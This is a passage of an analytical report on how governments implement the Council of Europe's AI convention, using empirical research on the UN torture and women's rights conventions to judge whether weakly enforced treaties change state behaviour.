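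In 2020 Switzerland's Federal Council adopted seven guidelines on AI for federal agencies. When the Federal Office of Communications surveyed the agencies in 2024, it found that the guidelines were well known and easy to understand, but too general to have much influence on the design of specific projects. Just over a third of respondents wanted changes, mainly more detail. The evidence is modest because officials were reporting on their own work. Still, the AI convention's principles are about as general as those guidelines, which suggests that any effect on Swiss agencies will depend on how detailed the bill is.

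The federal administration is planning its own use of AI without waiting for the bill. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) announces measures to carry out its strategy for AI in federal agencies and improve coordination. Much of the AI that matters most for people's rights will be outside federal control, because the cantons, Switzerland's 26 regional governments, run most of the police. The cantons would also have to carry out the treaty themselves in the areas they control, but the legal analysis did not examine their laws.

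### Would Switzerland have regulated AI without the treaty?

There is unusually good evidence on this question, because Swiss officials wrote down what not ratifying would look like. The overview gave the Federal Council three main options:

1. Continue to regulate AI sector by sector and not ratify the treaty. The government would propose no general rules on AI for the time being.
2. Ratify the treaty, with either a minimal or a more extensive set of new rules.
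3. Ratify the treaty and also bring Swiss law into line with the EU's AI Act.

The government chose to ratify without copying the AI Act. If it would otherwise have taken the first option, the general rules on risk assessment and supervision result from the treaty. The bill's contents also suggest this, since they closely follow the gaps the lawyers found by reading the treaty.

But the first option was only one of those listed in the overview, and may not show what Switzerland would have done without the treaty. The Federal Council had commissioned the overview in November 2023, six months before the Council of Europe adopted the treaty. It had already promised a basic decision on AI regulation in its plan for 2023 to 2027, and members of parliament and campaigners were pressing for one. Swiss exporters also had reason to want rules close to the EU's, because the AI Act affects 12 of the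 20 product sectors in which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's safety checks. Without a treaty to ratify, the government might have moved further towards the AI Act, which, according to the overview, would require much more extensive changes to the law.

The dates also leave the treaty's effect on Switzerland unclear. In November 2023, while Switzerland was chairing the treaty negotiations, the Federal Council asked for options compatible with both the treaty and the AI Act, so the treaty was affecting its plans before the text was final. In 2019, before the negotiations, a government working group had found existing Swiss law sufficient in principle, though it wanted clarification in some areas.

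Switzerland would probably have passed some new rules on AI even without the convention. It is less likely that it would have prepared a general duty to assess risks to human rights and a body to supervise that duty, at least on this timetable. This resembles the effect on a government's agenda that Simmons describes, though any effect so far is only on a draft. There is also a selection effect, since the country doing most to prepare chaired the talks, and its experience is a poor guide to what Georgia or the United States will do.

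### The EU's answer is a law it already had

The EU decided to carry out the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law where it applies. The European Commission argued that the two texts have the same definition of AI, largely the same scope and overlapping duties. Unlike the Swiss analysis, the Commission's proposal identified no gap that would need new legislation. EU governments had adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before anyone signed the treaty.

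The Act already imposes many duties on public authorities. It bans some practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. Before using most types of high-risk system, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights and arrange for competent staff to oversee the system. Most public bodies must also register their use of such systems in an EU database, though the entries for policing and migration will not be public. National regulators can impose penalties under the Act, whereas the treaty provides for none.

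Ratification adds fairly little to this. The EU will have to report to the other parties on how it carries out the treaty and listen to their recommendations. EU courts also rank treaties that the EU has joined above its ordinary legislation and try to interpret that legislation consistently with them. So once the treaty is in force, a lawyer could argue that a judge should read an unclear provision of the AI Act in light of the treaty's articles on remedies. The treaty's wording is probably too open-ended for anyone to win a case on it alone.

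If the treaty requires anything that EU law does not, it most likely concerns AI that the Act does not class as high-risk. The Act places few duties on such systems, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications notes that it contains few rights for individuals. The treaty has no comparable risk classes. For these systems, the Commission relies on other EU law, including data protection and discrimination rules. If those laws leave a gap, the EU would be in breach of the treaty without having noticed, and it would be up to the other parties to point this out.

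The European Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the treaty's Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the treaty entered into force with the EU and four other parties with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The parties must agree on the rules of procedure by consensus, so the others could block this. If they did, the Commission would propose letting EU member states join the treaty alongside the EU, which would also give them votes.

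The Commission also proposes that, at the conference, it should "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on AI that protects national security interests. The largest party would therefore not discuss the uses that the treaty exempts, and its members would have no seats of their own from which to discuss them.

### Delays to the AI Act

The EU is carrying out the treaty mainly through the AI Act, so the Act's timetable matters more than the treaty's. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. For uses such as policing, migration and welfare benefits, the proposal set December 2027 as the latest date. Committees of Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, were examining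 the proposal in March 2026 (*Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, 2026). The EU completed its ratification of the treaty while it was considering this delay.

Public authorities already had a much longer grace period. Under the Act as passed in 2024, high-risk systems intended for public authorities and in service before August 2026 did not have to comply until August 2030, unless their design changed significantly. For example, a benefits office that bought a program in 2025 to score claimants for fraud could have used it for five years before the high-risk requirements applied, as long as it left the program essentially unchanged. Data protection law and the ECHR would still have covered the program during that time.

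This is also a problem for the treaty, because Article 16 requires parties to have measures for assessing risks once they have joined, with no exception for older systems. If the treaty enters into force before 2030, the EU will have to show that other laws fill the gap or argue that a gradual introduction is an appropriate measure. The treaty's flexible wording makes the second argument quite easy.

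### Three declarations on private firms

Only three signatories had made the required declaration on private firms by October 2026.

Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private firms. Its declaration has the strongest wording of the three and contains no conditions. It may require little extra from Norway, however, because the government was already planning to bring the AI Act into Norwegian law and published a draft for that purpose in 2025.

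In its declaration, the EU also promised to apply the principles and obligations to firms that sell or use AI in the EU, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and noted that other EU laws may contribute. In effect, the EU has promised its treaty partners that it will apply its own law. The declaration does not commit the EU to keeping the Act as it was in 2024, so lawmakers could weaken the promise by weakening the Act.

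Ukraine chose the other route and declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". It did not say what they would be. Apart from that choice, its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3, so it gives the other parties nothing to check. (Ukraine separately declared that the treaty would not apply in territory occupied by Russia until it had regained full control there.)

The Commission pushed for these declarations in the negotiations, but on this evidence they have produced little. A declaration is useful if it names a law or a regulator, as the EU's does, but the conference cannot reject an empty one.

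### American rules changed with the president

President Biden's administration signed the Council of Europe treaty in September 2024. The United States had not ratified it by October 2026, and the treaty's database entry shows no withdrawal of the signature under President Trump.

In March 2024, six months before the United States signed the convention, a White House budget office memorandum required federal agencies to test, monitor and assess the impact of any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not meet these conditions by December 2024, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memorandum that April.

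The new version kept more than many people expected. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal, and they had a year to comply. But the budget office dropped separate requirements to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination and to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Those requirements were among the closest to the treaty's articles on equality and procedural safeguards. Both versions excluded national security systems.

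The rules that survived are older than the American signature, so the treaty should not be credited with them. There is also no sign that the signature gave any protection to the rules that did not survive. At most, the case shows that a signature does little when a new government has different priorities. Negotiators had loosened the treaty's rules on private firms to accommodate the United States.

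### Britain has signed but not ratified

When Britain signed the treaty, its government said it would work with regulators, the devolved governments and local authorities to implement it. By October 2026, Britain had neither ratified the treaty nor made a declaration on private firms. Britain is a dualist country, so it would need to legislate wherever existing law or practice fell short of the treaty's requirements.

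Britain's Parliament has passed one relevant law since the signing, and in some respects it loosened the rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions about people solely by automated means in more situations than before. They must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and have a human intervene. Articles 14 and 15 of the treaty require similar safeguards, so Britain could probably ratify it without reversing the change.

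### What public registers can and cannot show

Laws and declarations are only indirect evidence of how governments use AI. Three countries publish lists of the AI systems their public bodies use, and in principle these lists could show whether a treaty changes that use.

The largest public list of government AI uses is the American federal inventory, which began with an order that Trump signed in December 2020. Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses at the end of 2024, over twice as many as a year earlier. The list leaves out intelligence agencies and national security systems, and the Defense Department does not have to publish its individual uses. It also excludes state and local governments, which run most American police forces.

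Britain introduced a standard format for records of algorithmic tools in November 2021, published the first records in mid-2022 and made them compulsory for central government departments in early 2024. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security, and local councils and police forces may publish records voluntarily. Compliance was poor at first, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

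The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022 and had several hundred entries two years later, many of them from municipalities. It is broader than the treaty because it includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI. No general law obliges public bodies to use the register, so it may omit some algorithms that are in use.

All three registers began before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty did not create them. Their totals are also a poor measure of its effect, because a rising count can mean that agencies are using more AI or that they are reporting their use more honestly. The treaty might well encourage honest reporting without changing how much AI agencies use. The Dutch register is even harder to interpret because the Netherlands will be bound only through the EU, which has its own rules on registration.

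The treaty does not yet bind these governments, so researchers cannot compare their use of AI before and after it took effect. Such a comparison would also need similar records from countries that had not joined. It would be more useful to know whether an agency assessed each AI system before using it, what it changed as a result, and how many systems it abandoned. If the first parties included these questions in the format for national reports, researchers could start collecting comparable answers from about 2029.

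## The Convention against Torture

Until the AI convention takes effect, the best evidence on weak enforcement comes from older treaties. The UN Convention against Torture is among the most closely studied of these, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same records. Some found more torture in states that had joined than in others, some found better treatment, and some found that joining made no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured abuse and which countries and years they compared.

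### A flat ban with weak supervision

The UN adopted the convention in December 1984, and it took effect in June 1987. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that officials intentionally inflict, or allow others to inflict, for purposes such as getting a confession, punishing someone or intimidating them. Pain that results only from lawful punishment does not count. Each party must make torture a crime, take effective measures to prevent it, train police and prison staff, and compensate victims. British and Spanish courts used the convention's extradition rules against Pinochet.

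These duties are much stricter than those in the AI convention, and the supervision is a little stronger too. Parties report to a committee of ten independent experts. The committee can hear complaints from other governments only if the accused state has accepted Article 21, and from individuals only if that state has accepted Article 22. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, counted 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996, of which 38 ratified the convention and only five accepted both articles. Since 2006 a separate protocol has let inspectors visit prisons in states that join it, but most research uses data from before then.

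### Hathaway's comparison of 166 countries

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) tested the common assumption among lawyers that states mostly keep their treaties. The torture data came from the US State Department's yearly reports on other countries from 1985 to 1998. Coders scored the wording of each report from 1 to 5. A country scored 1 if there were no allegations of torture, 3 if the report mentioned "some" or "occasional" incidents, and 5 if it called torture "widespread" or routine.

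| Average torture score (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The convention, all countries | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| The convention, full democracies only | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Article 21 (complaints by other governments), all countries | 2.06 | 2.85 |

Countries that had ratified the convention scored almost the same as those that had not, and among full democracies, ratifiers scored slightly worse. The only large gap was for Article 21, probably because governments that rarely torture have little to fear from complaints and are therefore more willing to accept it.

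Hathaway then estimated whether countries that had ratified did better or worse than expected, given characteristics such as wars, population, income, level of democracy and the previous year's torture score. She used the number of years since ratification to allow for an effect that built up slowly. If the treaty worked, more years of membership should have gone with less torture.

Instead, ratification was associated with more torture. This result was statistically significant when Hathaway compared countries with one another, but not when she added a separate term for each country to account for its permanent differences from the others. Among full democracies, it remained significant even with these terms, but it disappeared when the group included less complete democracies.

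This is weak evidence that the convention does harm. If the link comes mostly from permanent differences between countries, those with brutal police forces may have been more likely to ratify. Adding country terms also leaves less variation in which to detect a real effect, so the weaker result does not rule one out. Hathaway acknowledged that worse governments might be keener to join, and that outsiders might know more about abuses in countries that had joined.

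The study had more influence as evidence against the view that human rights treaties improve practice. Hathaway looked at torture, genocide, unfair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament, and found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice in any of these areas. Hathaway's explanation was that governments can get credit for ratifying a treaty without acting on it, and that this credit can even reduce the pressure for real change.

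### Fifteen years after ratification

One defence of the convention was that governments need time to retrain police, build courts and change habits. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, tested this on repressive governments. They used Amnesty International's reports on 182 states from 1976 to 2003 and a five-level scale covering political imprisonment and killings as well as torture. They classed a state as repressive if it scored 3 or worse when it ratified, meaning that political imprisonment was extensive and political murder might be common.

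Repressive governments joined the torture convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as readily as others. To see whether these governments later improved, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui repeated their calculation for every interval from one to fifteen years after ratification. This allowed for uneven progress, which Hathaway's running count of years could have missed. They could not distinguish either treaty's effect from zero at any interval.

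The most violent governments, those at level 5, had an estimated chance of about 50 per cent of moving to any better level, and the chance was about the same whether or not they had ratified the convention. The test was generous, because a move from level 5 to level 4 counted as reform even though murders and disappearances are still common at level 4.

Earlier research suggested that treaties work better in democracies and in countries with many campaigning organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found the same for the covenant across all states, but neither condition reliably helped in repressive ones. They concede that the treaties may have kept some governments from getting worse. Their scale also might not show a fall in torture if political killings and imprisonment continued as before. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that the worst governments just need more time to comply.

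### Why multiparty dictatorships torture and ratify

Vreeland studied the odd pattern that dictatorships that torture are more likely to join the Convention against Torture than those that don't. On one measure, no dictatorship free of torture ratified it in the period studied. Those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent.

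Vreeland's explanation starts with political parties. In a dictatorship that bans all opposition, people know that dissent will bring punishment, so few risk it and the government has less reason to torture. If a dictator legalises other parties, some criticism becomes acceptable but nobody knows exactly how much, so more people go too far and the police torture more people. Opposition parties can also press the government for concessions. Joining the convention is an easy concession to make, especially if the government does not accept Articles 21 and 22, and members of opposition parties have a personal interest in it.

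The data fit both parts of this account. Vreeland estimates that a dictatorship with little torture in a given year has a 14 per cent chance of practising high levels of it the next year if it has several parties, and a 7 per cent chance if it does not. Dictatorships with several legal parties made up 45 per cent of the observations, but 26 of the 38 dictatorships that ratified the convention. In Cameroon, the average torture score under Paul Biya rose from 2.2 to 4.4 after he legalised parties. Chile legalised parties and signed the convention in the same year, 1987.

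Closed dictatorships may only appear to torture less because they hide it better. To test this, Vreeland repeated the analysis using only dictatorships that eventually allowed other parties, assuming that earlier torture would then have come to light. The pattern held, though the evidence was weaker in some versions. Vreeland admits that nobody can rule out torture that stayed hidden.

If this account is right, dictatorships that ratify the convention would torture more than those that don't, even if the convention had no effect. This is a reason to doubt that joining made governments torture more.

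Hill (2010), in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior*, tried to account for such differences by matching members with similar non-members. Ratifying the UN women's rights convention was associated with better treatment of women, but ratifying the torture convention was still associated with more torture. The torture finding could still reflect unrecorded pressures like the ones Vreeland describes, or a fault in the torture scores.

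### Fariss's correction for stricter monitors

All of these studies rely on scores that coders derived from annual reports, and they treat a score of 3 as meaning the same thing in 1985 and in 2000. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the meaning of the scores had changed. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, he found that monitors searched harder over time, looked in more places, and classed more acts as abuse. A beating in a police station that nobody would have reported in 1985 might appear in a later report as torture.

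This could make a useful treaty look harmful. Suppose police in one country beat 100 prisoners in 1985 and monitors record 40 of the cases. The country ratifies in 1995. By 2005 the police beat 60 prisoners, but monitors now record 54. Actual abuse has fallen by 40 per cent, while recorded abuse has risen by 35 per cent. More countries belong to the treaty in later years, so monitors apply the stricter standard to members more often than to non-members.

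Fariss's correction works in four steps.

1. It treats a government's true respect for people's physical safety as a quantity that nobody observes directly, and estimates it for each country and year from several imperfect records.
2. It separates these records into two kinds. Some are scores that coders took from each year's human rights reports. The others are lists of mass killings and similar events, which researchers compile afterwards and revise as evidence emerges.
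3. It lets the standard behind the annual scores change from year to year, but holds the standard for the killings fixed.
4. It compares the two. If mass killings become rarer while the annual scores stay flat, the model infers that monitors have become stricter and that governments have improved.

For the annual scores, the model can be written as

P(score of *k* or worse) = F(α<sub>k,t</sub> − βθ<sub>i,t</sub>)

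Here θ<sub>i,t</sub> is the true level of respect in country *i* in year *t*, and β is how closely the score follows it. The threshold α<sub>k,t</sub> is the standard for category *k* in that year, and F is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. If monitors become stricter, α rises, and a country becomes more likely to get a bad score even though θ is unchanged. The standard for the lists of killings is assumed to stay the same over time, so their α has no *t*.

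In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2017) argues that the rising standard had concealed real improvements. Using the corrected scores, he finds that ratifying the torture convention is associated with more respect for human rights, which reverses the earlier result. As the earlier paper acknowledged, this may be because governments that already respected rights were more likely to join, because the convention helped, or both. Under either explanation, the convention no longer appears to serve merely as cover for abusive governments.

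The correction is persuasive about the general problem, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the standard for killings stayed fixed. If researchers also became better at finding massacres, the model would underestimate the improvement. A more serious problem for this treaty is that governments may have stopped killing large numbers of people but tortured as much as before. The model combines both kinds of abuse in one measure of respect, so a fall in killings could appear as progress on torture too.

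Earlier researchers had checked whether monitors examined a country more closely once it had joined. Hathaway found that the State Department tended to judge countries more leniently just after they ratified. This check doesn't address Fariss's concern that the standard became stricter for all countries. However, Hathaway's calculations included a general time trend, which should have removed some of this distortion if standards rose steadily and equally everywhere.

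### The objection from long-term trends

Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, accept that governments have become less repressive but question whether treaties caused much of the change. On Fariss's own scores, the improvement seems to have begun in the 1970s, before most countries ratified the torture convention in the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. The causes that started the improvement may also have kept it going.

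The treaty's effect is hard to isolate. Countries almost never leave a human rights treaty, so each one joins at most once, and later years have more members. If rights also improve gradually, comparing member years with non-member years partly compares later years with earlier ones, and can show a benefit even if the treaty did nothing. Countries' records also change slowly. Scores from 1980, before the torture convention existed, account for 56 per cent of the variation between countries in 2000.

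Chilton and Posner first plotted countries' scores in the years before and after ratification, and saw no sign that improvement sped up when countries joined. They then applied five standard ways of accounting for trends to three human rights treaties, using six measures of human rights. Some of these tests gave positive results, but not consistently.

Chilton and Posner's last test used false ratifications. They assigned countries to ratify at random, ran the same calculation, and repeated this many times to see how large an "effect" chance alone would produce. The positive estimates for the real treaties fell within that range. The test catches a method that finds effects where there cannot be any. Chilton and Posner cite Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, who used the designs of many published studies to "show" that joining international institutions improved things those institutions had nothing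 to do with.

The objection greatly weakens the case for attributing Fariss's positive result to the convention, because a treaty adopted in 1984 cannot have started an improvement that began in the 1970s. But it does not prove that the convention had no effect. Chilton and Posner call their calculations a simplified version of existing research, and they did not test whether treaties work only in certain kinds of country. Their tests would also miss any effect on states that did not join, a possibility Hathaway raised in 2002.

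### Where the convention seems to work better

Simmons, who objects to the search for one uniform effect, found that the right not to be tortured was among those better respected after ratification, especially in countries that were neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. Simmons expected campaigners to achieve most in these countries. According to Chilton and Posner's summary of the results, seven of 13 agreements were associated with better practice, and the benefits were largely confined to this middle group.

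The transitional group is very broad. It includes any country that was not stably autocratic or stably democratic throughout the post-war period, so whether a country belongs to it can depend on what happened after it ratified. If a government ratified in 1990 and lost power to a democratic movement in 1995, the country would count as transitional partly because of the later change. This makes the finding less useful for predicting which new members of a treaty will improve.

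Conrad and Ritter (2013) argue in *Treaties, Tenure and Torture* that a treaty's effect depends on how secure a leader is in office. A treaty encourages protest, which a leader may want to suppress, but it also makes a court case more likely, which is a reason for restraint. Leaders who might soon lose power care most about the protest, while those who expect to stay have more to lose from years of litigation. In the data, joining the torture convention was associated with less repression under secure leaders and had no detectable effect under insecure ones.

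This is hard to reconcile with Simmons, because countries in political transition often have insecure leaders. Both could be right if the benefits in those countries came under fairly secure leaders, but that would need a separate test. The two accounts also imply different strategies for governments' critics, since one relies mainly on campaigners and the other on judges.

Lupu (2013) argues in *Best Evidence* that treaties protect some rights better than others because courts need evidence, and some abuses leave more of it. A government that closes a newspaper leaves plenty of proof, but torture usually happens in a closed room, where the only witnesses may be the victim and the torturers, and the police control the files. Lupu studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers both torture and civil freedoms under a single committee. Joining the covenant improved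 respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but not protection from torture and similar abuses.

*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (Powell and Staton, 2009) treats ratifying the torture convention and obeying it as a joint choice that a government makes with its own courts in mind. Members with effective courts may therefore comply better partly because, among countries with such courts, the governments most likely to torture did not join.

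These findings are more plausible than a single effect for every country, but they warrant some caution. Researchers can choose among many treaties, outcomes and groups of countries, and some combinations will show a benefit by chance. Chilton and Posner think this freedom helps explain why so many papers report positive results. Lupu's study is probably the most useful, because it compares rights within one treaty and gives a clear reason for the difference.

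### Governments get little in return for ratifying

Hathaway's explanation of empty ratification assumed that governments gain something from it, such as aid, investment or praise. Nielsen and Simmons (2014), in *Rewards for Ratification*, point out that many scholars had repeated this idea but none had tested it. They checked whether countries received more foreign aid, more trade and investment agreements, or more public praise if they had made any of four commitments: the torture convention, its Article 22 on individual complaints, the covenant on civil and political rights, and the covenant's own complaints procedure.

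Nielsen and Simmons found almost no evidence that governments were rewarded for ratifying. Governments could have ratified in the mistaken hope of a reward, but Nielsen and Simmons argue that they would eventually have noticed that other countries got nothing. Donors also have better evidence of how a government behaves than whether it has ratified a treaty. When the US Congress restricted aid in 1975 to governments with severe abuses, it commissioned detailed reports on each government's behavior rather than relying on treaty membership.

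This makes Vreeland's explanation more plausible than Hathaway's, at least for dictatorships, because a government can ratify to satisfy parties at home without expecting anything from abroad. It also removes one reason to think that ratification makes conduct worse, since governments that receive no credit for joining cannot easily use that credit to resist demands for change.

The claim that the convention increases torture now looks weak. The original evidence depended on the method used, multiparty dictatorships could also explain it, and Fariss's correction reverses it. The claim that the convention reduces torture everywhere is not much stronger, because the improvement began too early for the convention to have caused it. A modest benefit is still plausible where courts work and leaders have reason to fear them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's finding of no visible effect still seems the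 best estimate for the most repressive governments.

### What this means for conduct that is hard to prove

A government's use of AI can be as hard to prove as torture. Torture victims know what happened to them but may have no proof, while people flagged by a program may not know they were flagged, even though the agency may have the proof in its files. Software can record which version ran, what data it used and what it recommended. If the law requires agencies to keep such records and hand them over, an unlawful automated decision could be easier to prove than torture. On Lupu's account, the AI convention's duties on documentation and complaints would then matter more than its general principles.

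Governments may also respond to scrutiny by changing their methods. Vreeland cites research by Darius Rejali on "clean" torture, which leaves few marks and may appeal to police because outsiders are watching. An agency under similar pressure could relabel its AI programs as advisory, or keep fewer records of what they recommended. A count of automated decisions would then fall without any change in how the agency treated people.

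Fariss's work suggests that the first figures after the AI convention takes effect could wrongly make members look worse than non-members. Members will have to document their systems and look for risks, so they will probably find more faults than before, while non-members that do not look will appear to have fewer. Researchers would need at least one measure that does not depend on how hard each government searches, such as an outside test of the same kind of system in both groups of countries.

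Anyone measuring the effect of an AI treaty will also need figures from before governments join. Otherwise they could mistake the continuation of an earlier trend for an effect of the treaty, as Chilton and Posner suspect happened with torture. Nobody can go back and inspect a police cell from 1985 by today's standards, but if an agency keeps its old programs and test data, auditors can run them again and judge the old and new systems by the same criteria.

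## The women's rights convention, its reporting duty and its reservations

Researchers often cite the UN's 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (the women's convention) as the best evidence that a human rights treaty without sanctions can work. Governments that join promise to end discrimination in areas such as politics, education, work and family life. The convention on children's rights is the only human rights treaty with more parties. Discrimination is easier to observe than torture, because anyone can count the women in a parliament or the girls in a school.

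The convention's supervision is weak. Governments report to a committee of 23 experts, which can criticise but not punish them. Individuals could not complain to the committee until a separate protocol took effect in 2000.

### Political rights improved most

Hill's 2010 matching study linked the torture convention to more torture, but it linked the women's convention to better political and social rights for women. It found no link to better economic rights. Englehart and Miller's *CEDAW Effect* (2014) found a similar pattern, with the largest gains in political rights, smaller gains in social rights and none in economic rights. It tested several other explanations for the gains and found little support for them. But the convention was far from the strongest influence. In one analysis that looked for effects five years later, economic development and state capacity moved almost every country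 into the top category for women's political rights.

In a separate 2013 analysis, Lupu tried to account for selection by estimating how willing each government was to join treaties in general and comparing governments that were similarly willing. Those that had joined the women's convention still treated women better than those that had not. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons looked at narrower outcomes, including girls' schooling and access to contraception, and found the clearest gains in countries in political transition and in those without an official religion.

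Economic rights may have lagged because governments have less direct control over them. A parliament can change election law, but pay and hiring depend largely on private employers. If so, the AI convention may also affect private firms less than public bodies, even where a government sincerely wants to regulate both.

Researchers disagree about which countries benefit. Cope and Creamer (2016), in *Disaggregating the Human Rights Treaty Regime*, link the women's convention to longer life expectancy and higher literacy among women, and to better economic, political and social rights. They find that the gains in rights depend on how democratic a country is. Hill and Watson (2019), in *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, found no support for either the theory that treaties work best in full democracies or the theory that they work best in partial ones. They suggest that researchers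 pay more attention to the kind of right a treaty protects.

Chilton and Posner's objection about long-term trends also applies here. Women's literacy and life expectancy have risen in most of the world since 1980, including in countries that joined late. So few states remain outside the convention that researchers must rely heavily on comparing early joiners with late ones. Even so, several methods point to the same conclusion about political rights, which is not the case for the torture convention.

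### How the reporting cycle works

Reporting is the convention's main tool, and it involves much more than submitting a report. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) describes a reporting cycle that is similar under all the main UN human rights treaties.

1. The government reports on the laws, court decisions and other measures it has adopted to carry out the treaty. Under the women's convention, the first report is due within a year of joining and later ones at least every four years.
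2. Campaigners and national human rights bodies can send the committee their own accounts, known as shadow reports. Some committees also send the government questions in advance.
3. Officials travel to Geneva and answer the experts' questions in two or three sessions of three hours each. Latin American governments typically send more than a dozen people, often including police chiefs, judges or staff from the ministries responsible.
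4. The committee publishes its conclusions, with recommendations for specific reforms. Most lawyers regard these as non-binding.
5. Journalists, campaigners and members of parliament can use the recommendations at home, and the committee asks about them at the next review.

The committees developed much of this cycle over time. The committee on racial discrimination, the first of them, began inviting government delegations only after the UN General Assembly recommended it in 1971. During the 1980s, members from the Soviet bloc prevented the committees from passing judgment on individual countries. The committees started publishing such judgments in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and states did not have to renegotiate the treaties to allow it.

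### Evidence that repeated reviews help

*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018) examined each country's history of reporting to the women's committee and found that reporting had a significant positive effect on women's rights. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) found a similar result for the torture convention. In both cases the benefit built up over repeated reviews. Governments that reported did not start with better records than those that did not, which counts against the simplest selection explanation, that governments with better records are more likely to report. Creamer and Simmons call the effects modest but clearly detectable.

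Studies of ratification may disagree partly because they count a government that joins and never reports the same as one that has answered the committee's questions five times. If most of the change comes from the reviews, the average effect of joining will look small.

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons looked for evidence of how reporting could change behaviour. They read every government report under four human rights treaties, up to 2011 for the treaty on torture and up to 2014 for those on women's rights, children's rights, and civil and political rights. They scored each report and counted shadow reports and newspaper articles.

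| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Candour: whether the report admits shortcomings and sets out steps to fix them | Rose over time, less clearly in recent years for children's rights and for civil and political rights |
| Responsiveness: how well the report addresses the committee's last recommendations | Rose, but stayed lower for civil and political rights |
| Statistics on relevant outcomes | Fewer than 10 per cent of reports on civil and political rights had any in 1990. Nearly all reports on women's and children's rights now do |
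| Shadow reports for each government report | Rose, most sharply for women's rights and for civil and political rights |
| Articles about reviews in Latin American newspapers | Peaked in the year of the review and stayed above the earlier level the year after |

Outside groups sometimes supplied facts that the government had left out. In Argentina, they told the women's committee that male prison staff were abusing women prisoners, which the official report had barely mentioned. Lawmakers have also used the committees' conclusions. In Mexico, reforms to a 2007 law on violence against women relied on recommendations from the women's committee, and legislators in Argentina cited the torture committee when they called for prison reform.

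Judges also refer to the committees' work. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), the Strasbourg court said that governments should interpret national security and public safety narrowly, and cited the UN Human Rights Committee's conclusions on a British report. The court found no violation in that case, so the committee's conclusions supported only a step in its reasoning.

### What the reporting studies leave open

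Creamer and Simmons showed that conditions that could lead to improvement were present, but they did not test whether each of these mechanisms caused improvements. They could not check the accuracy of governments' statistics. Much of their more detailed work covers Latin America, where courts, campaigners and newspapers have a fair amount of freedom. A critical newspaper article is less likely to appear, or to matter, in a closed dictatorship.

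Some of the trends may also have simpler explanations. Governments' reports became more responsive partly because some committees began sending governments specific questions. The UN has posted shadow reports online reliably only since about 2007, so part of the apparent rise in their number may come from better record-keeping. A country's total number of reviews can also only go up, so it may correlate with other long-term trends without causing them.

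Selection is also still possible. A new government that wants to improve women's rights may both send its overdue report and pass new laws. Richer countries report more often, presumably because they can afford the staff, and the same staff may make them better at carrying out reforms. Comparing governments' starting records does not remove these problems.

Some evidence from rich democracies is less encouraging. Creamer and Simmons cite interviews by Jasper Krommendijk in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, where officials were generally unwilling to learn much from reviews. Many signatories of the AI convention are also wealthy democracies with confident civil services. Their officials may see the report as paperwork about laws they already have, as the European Commission's approach to ratification suggests.

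Despite these doubts, the evidence on reviews is probably the best reason to expect a weakly enforced treaty to have some effect. The studies link improvement to reviews that governments go through repeatedly, and press coverage and parliamentary debates are a plausible way for the reviews in Geneva to influence national law.

### The steps missing from the AI convention

The AI convention requires reports, but they go to a conference of governments. Its text lacks several of the steps that seem to make the UN reviews useful.

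| Step | Women's convention | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At least every four years | First report within two years, then no set interval |
| Reviewers | Independent experts | Other governments |
| Questions | Experts question a delegation in person | No required questioning, though the conference can hold public hearings |
| Conclusions | Published recommendations for each country | Power to make recommendations, but no duty to assess each country |
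| Outside evidence | Established system of shadow reports | No established system |
| Follow-up | Committee asks what the government did about its last recommendations | None set |

In 1956, the UN asked its members to report every three years on how they were carrying out the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty. Half of them replied in the first round and more than 80 per cent in the second, a higher rate than many treaties achieve. But the governments on the UN's Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory review, and Cold War rhetoric dominated the discussion. Such results frustrated John Humphrey, a senior figure in the UN's early human rights work, but he still thought reporting might be the most practical method available.

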